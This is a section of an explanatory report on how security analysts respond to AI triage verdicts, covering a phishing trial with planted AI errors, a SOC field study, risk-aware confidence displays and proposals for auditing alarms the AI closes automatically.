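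### What analysts do when the AI is wrong

The best evidence about people comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The trial tested the company's own product, which sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious.

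One group of 56 analysts saw the AI's verdict and reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. The rest got the emails in the AI's order without knowing it. The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so the experimenters planted two in each set by labelling one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". They also told analysts that about 95% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct.

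| Email | AI verdict | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email, while a wrong "malicious" verdict made no statistically significant difference. Analysts in the AI group also spent longer on malicious emails, so they were probably checking the AI's "malicious" verdicts but not its "not malicious" ones. Knowing the accuracy figures did not prevent this. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

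The AI was still useful overall because it reduced false alarms. In the table's combined figures, analysts wrongly flagged about three out of 20 harmless emails with the AI and seven without it. They caught about 81% of malicious emails with it and 82% without it, because the harm from the planted "not malicious" verdict roughly cancelled out the gain on the other malicious emails.

In normal use, the product closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono defends this because analysts usually agree with those verdicts. But 54% of analysts caught the planted miss, which automatic closing would have let through. At the trial's error rate, analysts who read every email the AI judged harmless would find one more malicious email for every 37 they read. This seems worth doing when a single successful phishing email can let an attacker into a company. In the worked example,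 though, staff with the same skill would have to read about 176,000 closed alarms to find one that mattered.

A field study at a university's security centre found a similar pattern. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They deleted the recommended action from 24 of the 40 drafts with an "uncertain" verdict and from 10 of the 30 with a "malicious" verdict. They kept the recommendation in all 38 "benign" drafts and never added an action of their own.

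All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and analysts chose which ones to give the AI. Nobody independently checked the AI's accuracy, so the study can't show whether analysts relied on it too much. They were willing to overrule it, though, often because they knew the local base rate. For example, the AI was uncertain about a kind of connection that looks suspicious in isolation, but analysts knew that students at the university often set one up.

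The analysts also came to depend on the assistant quickly. Within about three months, one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Use had been low until the researchers added screenshots from the original data sources, which analysts could check at a glance. Easy checking is a good reason to use a tool more, but the screenshots show only what the AI looked up, so an analyst who checks them all could still miss evidence it never searched for.

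### Showing what an error would cost

Many systems show how confident the model is, but a high figure can mislead. Suppose an alarm has a 98% chance of being harmless, and a missed fault would cost 1,000 times as much as a check. The expected loss from ignoring the alarm is then 20 times the cost of checking it, even though "98% harmless" sounds like a reason to close it. A display could show the expected loss instead of the model's confidence.

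In a simulation for *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an alert was worth investigating if its chance of being real was above 1 in 11. With one of their two models, lowering the threshold from the usual 50% to this level reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and increased false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

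Nearly all of this improvement probably came from the lower threshold. The simulated analysts always followed the recommendation, so the result can't show whether real analysts would find the display persuasive. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 40 people but have not yet run it.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026), who works for a security company, tested ordinary confidence displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. They judged simulated alerts correctly 65% of the time when the AI showed only its confidence, and 82% when it also gave a written reason. Nobody worked without AI, so it is unclear whether showing confidence alone helped. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, so adding reasons may not help everyone.

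### Auditing what the model closed

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose two other safeguards for AI that would handle cybersecurity alerts on submarines. The system would keep every alert it handled automatically for later audit and regularly make the crew review a sample. They have not yet tested either safeguard on people or in simulation.

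Keeping closed alarms costs little, and it would be most useful when something else suggests a fault. If the 9,500 closed alarms in the worked example came evenly from 100 sites, an operator who got a call about one site would have only 95 to look through. To shorten an outage, staff need to be able to search the closed alarms while it is happening. If only auditors have access, the alarms can only help explain the outage afterwards.

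Forced review of a random sample is a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. In the worked example, staff who reviewed 100 closed alarms a day would come across an important one about once every 950 days. They could detect a model that had started closing hundreds of important alarms, but not one that missed a single important alarm every ten days. Reviewers who found nothing wrong for years would also have little reason to keep looking carefully.

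Reviewers should not see the model's verdict before making their own. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the AI's wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email far more often than those who worked without AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied too heavily on an AI less often when asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Tests on people therefore give this part of the safeguard some support, but forced review of closed alarms still needs its own trial.

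A centre could also plant known faults, as Bono did, to test both the model and the reviewers. If engineers fed 1,000 realistic test alarms to the model in the worked example, it would wrongly close about ten, and they could see which kinds it had missed. A heartbeat check would miss such errors, as it probably would have at Southwest Power Pool. Some of the test alarms could also go into the review sample, so that reviewers regularly saw alarms that mattered.

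Engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about. To detect other kinds, a centre needs evidence that doesn't pass through the model, such as test calls and customers' complaints. The centre could also let the model rank the most important alarms but never close them. If 200 of the 10,000 daily alarms concerned emergency calls, reading them all at a minute each would add at most 200 minutes of work a day.
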